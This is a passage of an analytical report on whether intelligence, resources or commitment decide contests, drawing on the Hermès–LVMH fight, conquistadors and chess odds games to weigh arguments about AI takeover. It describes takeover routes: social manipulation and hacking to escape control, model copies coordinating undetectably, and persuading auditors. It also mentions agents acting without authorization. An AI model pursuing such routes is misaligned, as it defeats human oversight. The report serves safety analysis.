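# How far intelligence, persistence and commitment determine success against opposition

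## The question and the terms it needs

People, firms, armies and governments often want something that others are determined to prevent. Whether they get it depends on how able they are, what they can spend, how often they can try again, how much they are willing to suffer, and whether they can bind themselves in advance to a course of action. Scholars of war, bargaining and business have long asked how much each of these matters. The question now also applies to artificial intelligence (AI), because a well-known argument that advanced AI is dangerous rests on the assumption that a system far more intelligent than its human opponents would beat them.

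### A takeover that failed

In October 2010 LVMH, the French owner of Louis Vuitton and the world's largest luxury group, revealed that it had secretly built a large stake in Hermès, a smaller French maker of leather bags and silk scarves. Three branches of the founding family held more than 70 percent of Hermès and did not want to sell it. According to The Fashion Law's *Hermes vs LVMH a timeline of the drama*, LVMH had used equity derivatives and several financial intermediaries, each of which stayed below the 5 percent holding at which French law required disclosure. The stake soon reached 17 percent.

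In response, more than 100 of the family's relatives and associates agreed to pool 50.2 percent of the shares in a holding company and lock them up for 20 years, as Reuters' *Hermes gets extra shield from LVMH approach* (2011) reported when a Paris court cleared the plan. FashionNetwork's *Hermes family finalises holding to prevent takeover* adds that the finished company, H51, also had the first right to buy a further 12.3 percent if family members wanted to sell. Three years of lawsuits followed before LVMH and Hermès (2014) announced a settlement in September 2014. LVMH would distribute its Hermès shares to its own shareholders, and LVMH, its parent Dior and Groupe Arnault, the family firm of LVMH's chairman Bernard Arnault, agreed not to buy any more for five years.

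Ability explains LVMH's early success against Hermès. It acquired a sixth of the company against the owners' wishes, and they noticed too late to stop it. The family's advisers were also skilled, designing a structure that the French markets regulator agreed to exempt from the usual duty to buy out minority investors.

LVMH had more resources than Hermès. In September 2011, Reuters valued LVMH at 58 billion euros and Hermès at nearly 28 billion. But LVMH could buy only shares that their holders would sell, and analysts estimated that under 5 percent of Hermès shares were freely traded. LVMH kept buying, raising its stake to 22 percent in 2011 and about 23 percent by 2013, but came no nearer to control.

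Each relative who kept their Hermès shares showed a willingness to pay by refusing an exceptional price, more than 50 times the year's expected earnings. The company's chief executive said in 2011 that the family also had 829 million euros in cash and would use it to buy out other investors, according to nss magazine's *When Bernard Arnault tried to buy Hermès*.

The binding promise is the easiest part to underrate, since a family with 70 percent of the shares could in principle have kept refusing to sell. But those shares belonged to many people, any of whom might change their mind. The Independent's *‘Wolf in cashmere’ Bernard Arnault calls off the hunt for shares* (2014) recounts that commentators at the time thought Arnault could make his move if he eventually persuaded some of them to sell. The worry had some basis, because relatives with about 10 percent of the company stayed out of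 the pool. Once H51 existed, though, LVMH could have bought every share outside it and still held only 49.8 percent.

Arnault's other contests are a rough check on this reading. According to The Independent, he took control of LVMH in the late 1980s by exploiting a feud between the heads of Louis Vuitton and Moët & Chandon. He later lost a three-year fight for Gucci because a rival magnate, François Pinault, bought a stake to keep him out. He beat divided opponents but lost to opponents with a rich ally and to opponents who had bound themselves together. Three cases that differ in many ways can't isolate a cause, but they make it hard to explain the results by the bidder's skill alone.

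Whether LVMH "lost" depends on what it wanted. It always maintained that Hermès was a financial investment. The regulator concluded that LVMH had wanted influence, and fined it 8 million euros for "concealing each stage" of the purchase, according to the decision as quoted by FashionUnited. LVMH's *Hermès*, the company's statement on the ruling, stresses that the regulator found no insider trading or market manipulation. If profit was the aim, the campaign went very well, since shareholders made a capital gain of about 3 billion euros. We can only judge success against a stated goal, and parties to a contest have reasons to misstate theirs.

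### Ability, power and the other side

In this report, **intelligence** means cognitive skill at predicting, planning and solving problems. Writers on AI often use the word more broadly. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, paraphrases the philosopher Nick Bostrom as using it to mean an agent's ability to achieve its goals. Under this broad definition, whoever wins is the more intelligent by definition. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered a similar definition in conversation, and his companion asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) concedes that he had "basically defined intelligence as power". With the narrow sense, we can still investigate how much intelligence contributes to winning.

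**Power** is the ability to bring about the outcomes one wants even when others resist. Getting something nobody contests is not evidence of power. The Hermès family showed power when it kept ownership of its company despite a larger firm's determined effort to take it.

**Opposition** means other agents who act to prevent the outcome and adapt to the moves against them. The family was opposition because it rebuilt the ownership of the company in response to LVMH's moves, so a plan that had worked in September 2010 no longer worked a year later. A 5 percent disclosure threshold is only an obstacle, because it doesn't adapt and a clever lawyer needs to get round it only once.

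**Resources** are the money, people, machines, territory, access and time an agent can use in a contest. An agent can't freely convert one into another. LVMH, for example, had plenty of money but lacked access to the shares.

**Strategic capacity** is the ability to choose, carry out and revise plans against opponents who respond. It depends only partly on intelligence. An analyst may see the right move but be unable to get an organisation to make it. The members of a well-run organisation can carry out a decent plan, notice when it stops working and change it, even if none of them is unusually intelligent.

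### Persistence, resolve and commitment

Persistence, resolve and commitment are separable, though they often occur together and people commonly call all three "determination". **Persistence** is continuing to pursue a goal after failures, by the same or new means. **Resolve** is how much an agent is willing to endure rather than give way. **Commitment** is an act that removes or penalises one's own option of giving way later.

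Suppose three cousins own equal shares in a family firm, and all of them would like to keep an outside bidder from getting it.

Anna complains to the regulator and loses. She goes to court and loses again, then starts writing to the other shareholders. But she would sell her own shares to the bidder for a few percent above the market price. She has persistence, very little resolve, and no commitment.

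Bruno has done nothing to fight the bid except turn down an offer of twice the market price, and he would turn down five times the market price as well. He shows resolve, because only his unwillingness stops him from selling tomorrow. His persistence hasn't been tested, since he has made no attempt that could fail, and he has made no commitment that would prevent a sale.

Clara has only commitment. She would sell as readily as Anna, but some years ago, before there was any bidder, she put her shares into a trust that cannot sell them for 20 years.

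Bruno and Clara give the bidder the same refusal, but the bidder should treat the two quite differently. Bruno might accept a high enough price, but the bidder can't tell what that price is. Bruno's own statements are weak evidence, since he would say the same things if he were holding out for more money. Clara won't accept any price while the deed holds, and anyone can read the deed. The two refusals differ in **credibility**, the degree to which others believe that a threat or promise will be carried out. Clara's refusal is more credible, although she cares less about the firm than Bruno does.

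In the Hermès case, the family's lawyer told Reuters that the 20-year lock showed how little the family wanted to sell. An analyst quoted in the same report thought the lock would "reduce the temptation" to sell, which is closer to Clara's situation. Both may have been right, but about different relatives. Commitments also come in degrees. A third of H51's members would be free to sell from 2031, and LVMH's promise to stay away ran for five years.

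### Superpowers and decisive strategic advantage

The dispute about AI in its present form owes much to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A superintelligence, for Bostrom, is a system that vastly exceeds human levels of intelligence in virtually all areas. His sixth chapter asks what such a system would need in order to take control of the world, and names six "cognitive superpowers". The researcher Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, lists them with their uses in *Superintelligence 8* (2014):

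- intelligence amplification, with which the system raises its own intelligence;
- strategizing, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition;
- social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control;
- hacking, for stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, and again for escape;
- technology research, for creating military force and surveillance;
- economic productivity, for earning money to spend on the rest.

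A system strong in only some of these six superpowers might build the others, for instance by using skill at AI research to give itself social skills. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization, so an AI that could out-hack any single human team would not yet qualify. Many of the six are ways of acquiring resources. Bostrom is proposing how a system that started with little except intelligence could use it to gain money, machines, weapons and allies, not claiming that intelligence wins by itself.

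The fifth chapter introduces the other term, **decisive strategic advantage**, which is a large enough lead, in technology and other areas, for one agent to achieve complete world domination. The term is narrower than "dangerous", because an AI that destroyed humanity and itself at the same time would never have had a decisive strategic advantage.

*Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014) hosted a discussion that started from a rough estimate of the lead a team would need. With a billion-dollar budget, the team would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that even this would leave the team with a modest fraction of total output (a billion dollars times 10,000 is ten trillion). Another participant thought the estimate too demanding, because controlling the right small part of the economy, such as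 the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough, and a system good at theft would not need to produce anything. Christiano doubted that theft would work and expected that governments would confiscate a dominant firm's assets before they let it plunder theirs. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast gains in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised the world, but without such gains he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

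An actor with an advantage of this kind may not be willing to use it. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* treats the early Cold War as the closest precedent, when the United States had usable atomic weapons and the Soviet Union did not. Several American hawks argued for a preventive war, but President Eisenhower recoiled from the number of people it would kill. (The bombs of those years might not have been enough anyway; a participant in Grace's discussion pointed out that the Soviet Union had recently survived losing much of its territory, army and industry.) According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom contends that many of the factors that hold humans back, such as their reluctance to stake everything on an even chance of doubling it, would not apply to an artificial system.

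### Two opposed claims

People who accept all these definitions still disagree about what intelligence can do against opposition.

One claim is that **a large enough lead in intelligence makes up for any other disadvantage**. Its supporters point to humans' dominance over other animals, which Bostrom attributes to a slightly expanded set of cognitive functions. They add that the gap in intelligence could become far wider than any gap between people. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, reports a comparison shared by Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, that Einstein and the village idiot are much alike next to a superhuman AI, and the relevant distance is the one between either of them and a mouse. Goertzel, himself an AI developer, accepts the comparison but complains that both writers tend to show that a catastrophe is possible and then talk as if it were likely.

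The opposing claim is that **intelligence is one input among several, and often a minor one**. Patel argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to cooperate, and that the world's most powerful people are not its best abstract reasoners. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review that Grace quotes, uses the evolutionary evidence against the claim that intelligence brings power, because a much larger growth in brain size and complexity before humans appeared brought no comparable gain in power. He suggests that a supercomputer might be to us what an elephant is to a mouse. Pimpale records the more practical objection that a new weapon takes physical experiments, electricity and time as well as ideas, and that the victim may still be able to retaliate.

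Neither claim is about whether a large lead will ever exist. Some of Bostrom's best-known critics address that separate question. Brundage cites the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks innovation is too widely distributed for one project to pull far ahead, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suspects that intelligence may run into a wall of complexity. Even if both are right, it could still be true that anyone with a large lead would win.

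The two claims also conflict less than they seem to. Intelligence might matter modestly within the human range and overwhelmingly at some point beyond it. If so, the many stories about clever people losing to rich or stubborn ones would support the second claim but be only weak evidence against the first. The first claim is vague about what counts as "large enough". Unless its defenders say how large the lead must be, and against what disadvantage, they can explain any defeat of an intelligent agent by saying its lead was too small.

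When Bostrom's book appeared, the question concerned machines that nobody could build. By late 2026, AI agents, which are programs that take actions on computers to pursue a goal, were working for hours unaided, and some had acted on real systems without authorization. The people who had to find and stop those agents were already opposition in the sense defined above.

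## Intelligence told apart from power

If intelligence means cognitive skill, the more intelligent side can lose a contest, so anyone who expects it to win has to explain why. Defining intelligence broadly, as the ability to achieve one's goals, seems to make that explanation unnecessary.

### Winning by definition

Patel came to think the broad definition was a mistake because it would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. In Patel's view, Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider his government legitimate and it gives him authority. Patel suspects that games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead people about how intelligence relates to power, because their designers built them to isolate and reward strategic reasoning.

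By contrast, a forum writer in *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* defines intelligence as whatever lets an agent choose what happens, even against active opposition. The word comes from the Latin for "choose between". By this definition, building something more intelligent than all humans means handing it control, and the writer thinks the argument needs no further steps.

The argument is valid, but it shifts the difficulty to recognizing a machine that is "more intelligent" in this sense. Engineers can measure whether a system writes code or proves theorems better than people do, but not whether it would get its way against everyone, so nobody could recognize such a machine until it had won. Someone who accepted the definition could watch AI systems pass every test of reasoning and still not know whether to worry. The writer denies that today's language models are intelligent at all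 and thinks that improving them is probably fine.

The post also contains an argument that does not depend on the definition. In its model of a competitive video game, each additional 1,500 rating points triples a player's odds of winning. The best players are about eight such steps above an average one, which gives them odds of 3 to the power of 8, or 6,561 to 1. They make very few mistakes that an opponent can exploit, and they rarely do anything spectacular. A machine that was slightly more reliable than people at nearly every decision could beat them in the same way, without miraculous technology.

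Another forum writer doubts that better judgement would help so much. *Why should we assume that vastly increased intelligence results in vastly increased power?* gives the hypothetical example of a superhuman AI that picks an action with a 48 percent chance of success where a human would have picked one with 45 percent. The gain is small because nobody has the information needed to do better.

Both writers could be right, depending on how many decisions a contest contains. Suppose two agents each make 100 separate decisions, one succeeding 48 percent of the time and the other 45 percent. The better agent finishes with more successes about two times in three. With 1,000 decisions each, it does so about nine times in ten. A slight edge in judgement should therefore matter in a long contest of many small choices, and hardly at all in one that depends on a single gamble. But the calculation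 assumes that both agents have equal resources and that no early failure eliminates either one. A game's rules can guarantee both conditions, but few real contests have such rules.

### Cats and emus

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski (2016), in the talk *Superintelligence*, offered counterexamples from the animal world. Stephen Hawking could study his cat for years and predict its behaviour well, and still be unable to talk it into a cat carrier. Because Hawking was disabled, Cegłowski then replaced him with Einstein, who could grab the cat. But Einstein would be relying on muscle, and the cat might resist him successfully. The third example is the Australian army's 1932 campaign against emus that were damaging farms. The soldiers had machine guns, but the birds scattered and the army gave up.

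Hawking's cat is the most relevant of the three, because Cegłowski argues that an AI would begin as a program on a server and would have to achieve its goals by talking. But people, unlike cats, can follow an argument. Einstein's cat shows how little a single mind can do without tools or help. It doesn't show much about humans and cats in general, since humans decide where most cats live, what they eat and whether they breed, using doors, tinned food and veterinary medicine that no individual owner invented.

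The emus did face an organised opponent with modern weapons. The usual reply is that the Australians cared little about the outcome and stopped early. Their failure therefore doesn't show what a determined army could do. Still, the example is a reason not to assume that the cleverer side will always find it worthwhile to win.

### Who gets to the top

The evidence from Sweden is better, because military service there was compulsory and the armed forces tested almost every man at 18. In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018) linked the results for 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978 to their later careers. About 26,000 of them ran a company between 2004 and 2010. The armed forces had measured cognitive ability with tests of reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical comprehension. A psychologist had also interviewed each conscript and scored him on qualities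 such as willingness to take responsibility, emotional stability, initiative and persistence, together called noncognitive ability. The third trait studied was height, which is known to predict earnings.

The median head of a large company (one with assets above 10 billion kronor, or about 1.3 billion dollars) had scored higher than 83 percent of the population in cognitive ability and 92 percent in noncognitive ability, and was taller than 74 percent. Fewer than one in five of these executives were in the top 5 percent for cognitive ability, and as a group they scored slightly below doctors, lawyers and engineers.

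Adams and colleagues estimated how much three traits helped a Swedish man become a chief executive. Noncognitive ability received 58 percent of the weight, cognitive ability 31 percent and height 12 percent. A centimetre of height counted for about as much as 0.9 IQ points. For Swedish executives, at least, these results contradict Patel's guess that extreme power might be even less closely related to abstract intelligence than to height.

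Patel's broader point, that the most powerful people are not the cleverest, still holds. Combining the three traits with these weights puts the median large-company executive above 95 percent of the population. More than 60,000 men had a better combination, and about 18,000 of them worked in management without having reached as senior a position. The executives differed from other men much more in income than in ability. The median executive earned more than 99.9 percent of the population, and the three traits explained only about a tenth of his pay premium.

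The study covers only men and only one kind of power, running a company, which differs from running a country. A test taken at 18 also doesn't measure any political skill a person picks up later.

### Why the most powerful are rarely the cleverest

A trait can matter a great deal to success even if the most successful people are far from the highest levels of it. The figures in the Swedish study imply roughly 150 heads of large companies, or one man in 9,000. Their median cognitive score was about one standard deviation above the mean, or an IQ of about 115. If boards had chosen them on cognitive scores alone, they would have averaged about four standard deviations above the mean, or an IQ of about 160.

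One would expect this if cognitive ability correlated at about 0.25 with the whole mixture of qualities, connections and luck that gets a man the job. The chosen men would then have, on average, a quarter of the lead in ability they would have had if ability were the only criterion. Even this weak correlation has large effects on a person's chances. In a simple model where everything follows a bell curve, a man two standard deviations above average in cognitive ability is about seven times as likely to reach the top as an average man, and more than 60 times as likely as a man two standard deviations below average.

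The gap arises because the job calls for several qualities at once. Very few people are exceptional in any one of them, and almost nobody is exceptional in all, so boards looking for the best combination mostly find people who are good in all of them but exceptional in few.

In the Swedish data, company size and pay both rose with ability in a nearly straight line, though the slope was shallow and there was a great deal of scatter. The data don't look like the result of a threshold, which would produce a similar pattern in one respect. If a job required an IQ of 115 and nothing above that helped, the people who held it would also be clever without being the cleverest.

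Some able people never compete. The smartest person Cegłowski ever met was a roommate who lay around playing World of Warcraft. According to Science Norway, Knüpfer and his colleagues suspect that many of Sweden's ablest workers don't think a chief executive's pay is worth the pressure and uncertainty. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the 18,000 men in management had already chosen the career that leads to that job.

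The people who hand out power may also prefer a less clever candidate. In *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation*, a forum writer suggests that voters have reason to distrust a brilliant schemer, and can more easily check that a leader with plain, fixed principles will serve their interests. The writer uses "keyholder power" to mean power people have because the world is already set up to respond to them. For example, a billionaire's bank acts on his signature, and a kingdom accepts the heir. On this view, intelligence is mainly useful for gaining access that nobody has granted, as a hacker does.

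Control of the firm may explain one of the Swedish results. Founders and heirs who ran their family's firm scored about half a standard deviation lower in cognitive ability than the heads of non-family firms. The family firms may have had few relatives to choose from, though Adams and colleagues point out that these men may also have had useful connections and an early education in business.

### Cooperation as a rival explanation

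Patel thinks power comes from cooperation, since individual ability seems to explain so little of it. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who has written that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with their income, while a country's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well the country does. Patel thinks this is because people benefit from their neighbours' intelligence. More intelligent societies cooperate and save more, and they can organise work as complicated as making semiconductors. Richard Trevithick, for example, invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but Britain, which had many people like him, built an empire.

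The national comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. Much research of this kind has used a collection of national scores begun by the psychologist Richard Lynn, and critics object that for many poor countries the figures rest on small or unrepresentative samples. Wealth may also raise test scores rather than the reverse, since rich countries have better schools and healthier children. Scores do change with circumstances. Adams and colleagues had to adjust for a rise in average scores from one generation of conscripts to the next that was much too fast for genes to explain. But Patel doesn't need the national data. He needs only the claim that groups can turn ability into power in ways that individuals can't, and the example of Trevithick and Britain makes that plausible.

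The source of the 48 percent example applies the same idea to human evolution, the opposing side's preferred evidence. On this view, people are more powerful than chimpanzees because they have guns and metal cages. Many people developed these by trial and error and passed on what they learned; nobody worked them out from first principles. Chimpanzees may be intelligent enough for each step but lack a language in which to pass the steps on. An AI's opponents would already have language, so it couldn't gain the same advantage over them that humans have over other animals.

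The writer presents this as a possibility, saying that humans were "just intelligent enough to develop complex language". If so, the writer is conceding that a modest gain in intelligence did produce enormous power, by making a new kind of cooperation possible. The chimpanzee comparison would then be weak evidence about what happens when one individual outthinks another. It would instead raise the question of whether artificial minds could cooperate in some way that humans can't.

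### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo describes three cases from the early 16th century in which a small group of newcomers took over a much larger society.

Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people. Cortés took the emperor hostage in his own palace and ruled through him, then defeated a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him. In the summer of 1520 the people of the capital, Tenochtitlan, drove him out with heavy losses. He returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, and took the city.

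Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, while the empire was suffering from a plague and a civil war. He approached the emperor with promises of peace, ambushed his retinue and took him prisoner, then gave the Incas orders through him for months. Afonso de Albuquerque aimed to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. He had largely done so for Portugal by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers and sometimes against enemies who had more cannons.

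Technology helped all three, but Kokotajlo doubts that it was enough. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and left, Kokotajlo doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, even though they knew the country far better than Cortés did. He thinks they would have lacked "strategic and diplomatic cunning". The invaders knew whom they could recruit and when they could get away with breaking their word. Kokotajlo attributes this to experience. The Portuguese had spent more than a century taking ports around Africa, and Pizarro could learn from what Cortés had done.

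The objection Kokotajlo met most often was that disease explains the conquests. He answers that smallpox reached Mexico with the expedition sent to arrest Cortés, when the emperor was already a hostage, and that it killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies. Disease played no part in Afonso's success. Kokotajlo accepts that the epidemics caused chaos, which the Spaniards exploited. The more fragile the empires were, the larger this concession is. An epidemic can weaken a state by more than the share of people it kills, because the survivors may no longer have a working chain of command.

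The role of the allies is a more serious problem for his account. In the discussion after a later talk (*Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*), Kokotajlo estimated that 98 percent of Cortés's army was native. Another participant, citing *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, replied that the peoples of Mexico were looking for allies against each other, and especially against whoever was strongest. The Spaniards also left local rulers and systems of tribute in place for years after the conquest. Seen this way, the fall of Tenochtitlan was partly a victory for the Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs, who had found the Spaniards useful as allies. The Spaniards turned on these native allies only later.

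The records are biased towards the Spaniards. Gardiner points out in *The Aztec Empire* that the Spaniards' letters and memoirs recast the conquest as a just war and portrayed the native population as childlike. Stories of brilliant Spanish manoeuvres and gullible natives therefore come largely from men who had reason to tell them. Failed expeditions are also less well remembered. Kokotajlo estimates that between six and a dozen other parties wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar, and he isn't sure how many attempts failed elsewhere.

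Even if Kokotajlo's account is right, it isn't evidence about intelligence in the narrow sense, because nobody has shown that Cortés was better at solving problems than the Aztec commanders. He had experience of a kind of contest that was new to them. To apply the case to AI, Kokotajlo guesses, with a "perhaps", that greater intelligence would bring the same benefits as that experience. It might for a system that learned quickly on the spot, as Cortés had to, since he knew almost nothing about Mexico when he arrived.

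The three cases do count against the idea that a newcomer must begin with more strength than all its opponents combined. In the talk, Kokotajlo describes conquest as a diplomatic process of getting people to obey. A claimant wins one fight, gains allies as a result, and uses them in the next. The cases are also a problem for Patel's account of authority. Inca officials obeyed their emperor because they considered him the rightful ruler. Nobody considered Pizarro the rightful ruler, but he could use the officials' obedience for as long as he held the emperor captive.

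### Minds that can be copied

Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else by ordinary commercial means, and finds this more likely than a single AI outthinking the world. Developers now train AI systems on economically valuable tasks such as coding. He sees little connection between those skills and the ones that bring power, although he grants that a digital mind could have both. If power comes from getting large numbers of people to cooperate, a single AI would not have much power, however intelligent it was.

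An AI system could cooperate with copies of itself. A reader who replied to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that developers can run thousands of copies of one model, identical except for their immediate context, and that these copies might pursue a shared goal in ways humans could neither prevent nor detect. A human leader has to pay, persuade or frighten a thousand people into working towards one end, and some will pursue their own ends anyway. Copies of one model could start with the same aims, and one copy could pass its memory to the others as a file instead of teaching them. Patel's premise that cooperation is the main source of power therefore counts against his reassurance, because minds that cooperate more easily than humans should be able to acquire more power.

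Patel compares one AI with one politician, but that may be the wrong comparison, because there could be a great many AIs. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, estimates that the computing power available for AI, adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold each year. That figure is rounded down from 11.25, the product of yearly growth factors for hardware (about 1.5), investment (2.5) and algorithms (3). After ten years at that rate, the world could run about ten billion instances for every one it can run today, which is more than the number of people alive. The report describes superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of humans, and names large collectives of agents as one of four routes to it. The writer Holden Karnofsky has based an argument about AI takeover on a similar count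 of instances.

They also list reasons why the real numbers could be much lower. Investment may not keep growing at this pace, and more advanced models may each need far more computing power. In adversarial settings such as cyber-defence, attackers and defenders would both buy more computing power, so more copies overall wouldn't automatically favour either side. Copying also has drawbacks in a contest, because a trick that fools one copy will probably fool the rest. A crowd of different people doesn't have that weakness. Every copy also runs on a machine that somebody owns and can switch off, so an AI would still need the owner's permission or some way around it.

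### Winning arguments and holding authority

An AI could try to obtain that permission, or any other human help, by persuasion. To measure how well AI systems persuade, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

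The human persuaders were skilled and had strong incentives to do well. The "selected" members of the public were the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation, and the best of them could win £1,000. Many returned for a second experiment after coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

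| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion against control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected members of the public | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The lead over the coached debaters comes from a comparison within the second experiment only, so that row adds up to a slightly different total from the others. Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to humans, depending on the group.

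The AI's lead seems to have come from the volume of its writing rather than from a superior ability to read people and find the right words. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. For both humans and AI, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

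In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser whose firm had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect was no longer detectable, and there was no detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

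Winning an argument in this way is different from holding authority. A persuader has to change people's minds, whereas soldiers and civil servants routinely carry out instructions they disagree with because they recognise the office that issued them. The persuasive effect also fell by six-sevenths within months of a conversation, which doesn't happen to the authority of an office. Nobody in the experimental conversations argued against the AI, but in an election or a lawsuit the opponents would reply, possibly with the same AI. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that where both sides have access to the best systems, power could pass to the companies that build them, because those companies decide which positions their models will argue for.

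Persuasion matters more than its fading effects suggest, for two reasons. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, so an AI would have many chances to renew an effect that wears off, although nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. It also might need to persuade only a few people. Pizarro controlled an empire for months through one prisoner, and an AI that won over a few officials or auditors could benefit from the obedience of everyone who follows their instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues raise this worry about auditors, but their experiments can't show how hard such people would be to persuade, because the participants were paid volunteers in online surveys who could give away at most a pound.

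## Intelligence against greater resources

An AI that couldn't persuade anyone to help it would have to win with the resources it already had, probably against people who had far more. Some writers think no amount of intelligence could make up for the difference.

### The no-win argument

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes this case in *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, published in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. He doubts that anyone can build a mind better than people at everything, but for the sake of argument he imagines a machine 100 times smarter than a human at every kind of problem humans solve. In a chess game with equal forces, the best human player could at most hope for a draw against it. But if the machine had only its king and pawns, Hoel thinks he could beat it himself, with little practice, by trading off whatever it had left.

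His second example is StarCraft, a computer game in which players gather materials, build armies and fight in real time. Hoel concedes that the machine would win easily from an equal start. He guesses that great human players would win consistently with a 30-second head start, and that even a mediocre player could win with a better starting position. The machine might think 100 times faster than its opponent, but its workers and factories would still run at normal speed.

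Hoel then imagines a game called Conquer the World, in which a single agent has to subdue every nation on Earth without dying. He compares it to a game of StarCraft in which the machine starts with one worker and human bases cover the whole map. His argument rests on four premises:

1. Some contests offer one side no path to victory, so intelligence can't find one.
2. Small handicaps are often enough to put a very intelligent player in that position.
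3. Intelligence matters less as a contest becomes more complex, because predictions get worse and numbers, position and resources count for more.
4. An AI would start with almost nothing and fight all of humanity alone.

The first premise is sound, since a lone king can't beat a full army. The fourth describes only one possible situation. A reader of the essay replied that people might voluntarily hand over their decisions to AI, and an AI in that position would start with most of the pieces. Another reader thought Hoel's conclusion, that nobody could "consistently" win such a game, depended heavily on the word "consistently", since a conqueror needs to succeed only once. The third premise depends on how well anyone can predict events outside games. The second is the easiest to test, because chess players have long handicapped the stronger side.

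### Handicaps and ratings

In an **odds game**, the stronger player starts with pieces missing. "Rook odds" means playing without one rook. Players traditionally count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and the queen as 9, so a full set without the king is worth 39 points.

Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings. The gap between two ratings predicts the score, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A player whose rating is *d* points higher than the opponent's should score, on average,

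1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

per game. A lead of 100 points gives 64 percent, 200 points gives 76 percent and 400 points gives 91 percent. On the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, an International Master has a rating of about 2400, a grandmaster needs 2500 to earn the title, and the very best players exceed 2800. Websites such as Lichess keep their own ratings, which often run higher.

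A **performance rating** is the rating that would predict the score a player achieved against a given set of opponents. For a chess program that starts a rook down, it is the rating a human with a full set of pieces would need to do equally well, which gives a rough exchange rate between ability and resources.

The time allowed matters too. In bullet chess each player has about a minute for the whole game, in blitz three to five minutes, in rapid around 10 or 15, and in classical chess an hour or more. Players often get a few extra seconds for each move.

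### An amateur against Stockfish

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal reports playing odds games against Stockfish 14, a chess program with an estimated rating of 3549. He put his own rating at about 1100. By the Elo formula, he would have one chance in 1.3 million of winning with equal pieces.

When Stockfish played without its queen, titotal lost only one game in ten. He avoided obvious blunders and traded pieces whenever he could. He started with 39 points of material against Stockfish's 30, a lead of 30 percent. Trading off all the knights and bishops would make it 27 against 18, a lead of 50 percent, and leave Stockfish with fewer pieces for setting traps.

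He won two games out of four when Stockfish started without both bishops. When it started without one rook, he lost about 20 games in a row, drew one, and played about 30 more before he won. He had no chance when it was missing only a knight.

titotal's success rate against Stockfish fell from about 50 percent with two extra bishops to 2 percent with an extra rook, although the traditional count values a rook at only one point less than two bishops. His extra rook sat in the corner for the first part of the game, and by the time he could bring it out, Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference. An advantage in resources helps only if its owner can use it before the opponent makes up for it.

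The side with greater resources also has to know how to use them. Titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimated that an extra knight makes up for about 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is an International Master, but perhaps 50 when that player is an average eight-year-old. An extra knight hardly matters between beginners because they lose pieces so often.

Titotal meant the experiment as a response to an argument by Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity facing an advanced AI to an amateur facing a chess grandmaster, where the amateur can't expect to win whatever the details. Titotal answered that an amateur can expect to win if given an extra queen.

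### An engine that expects mistakes

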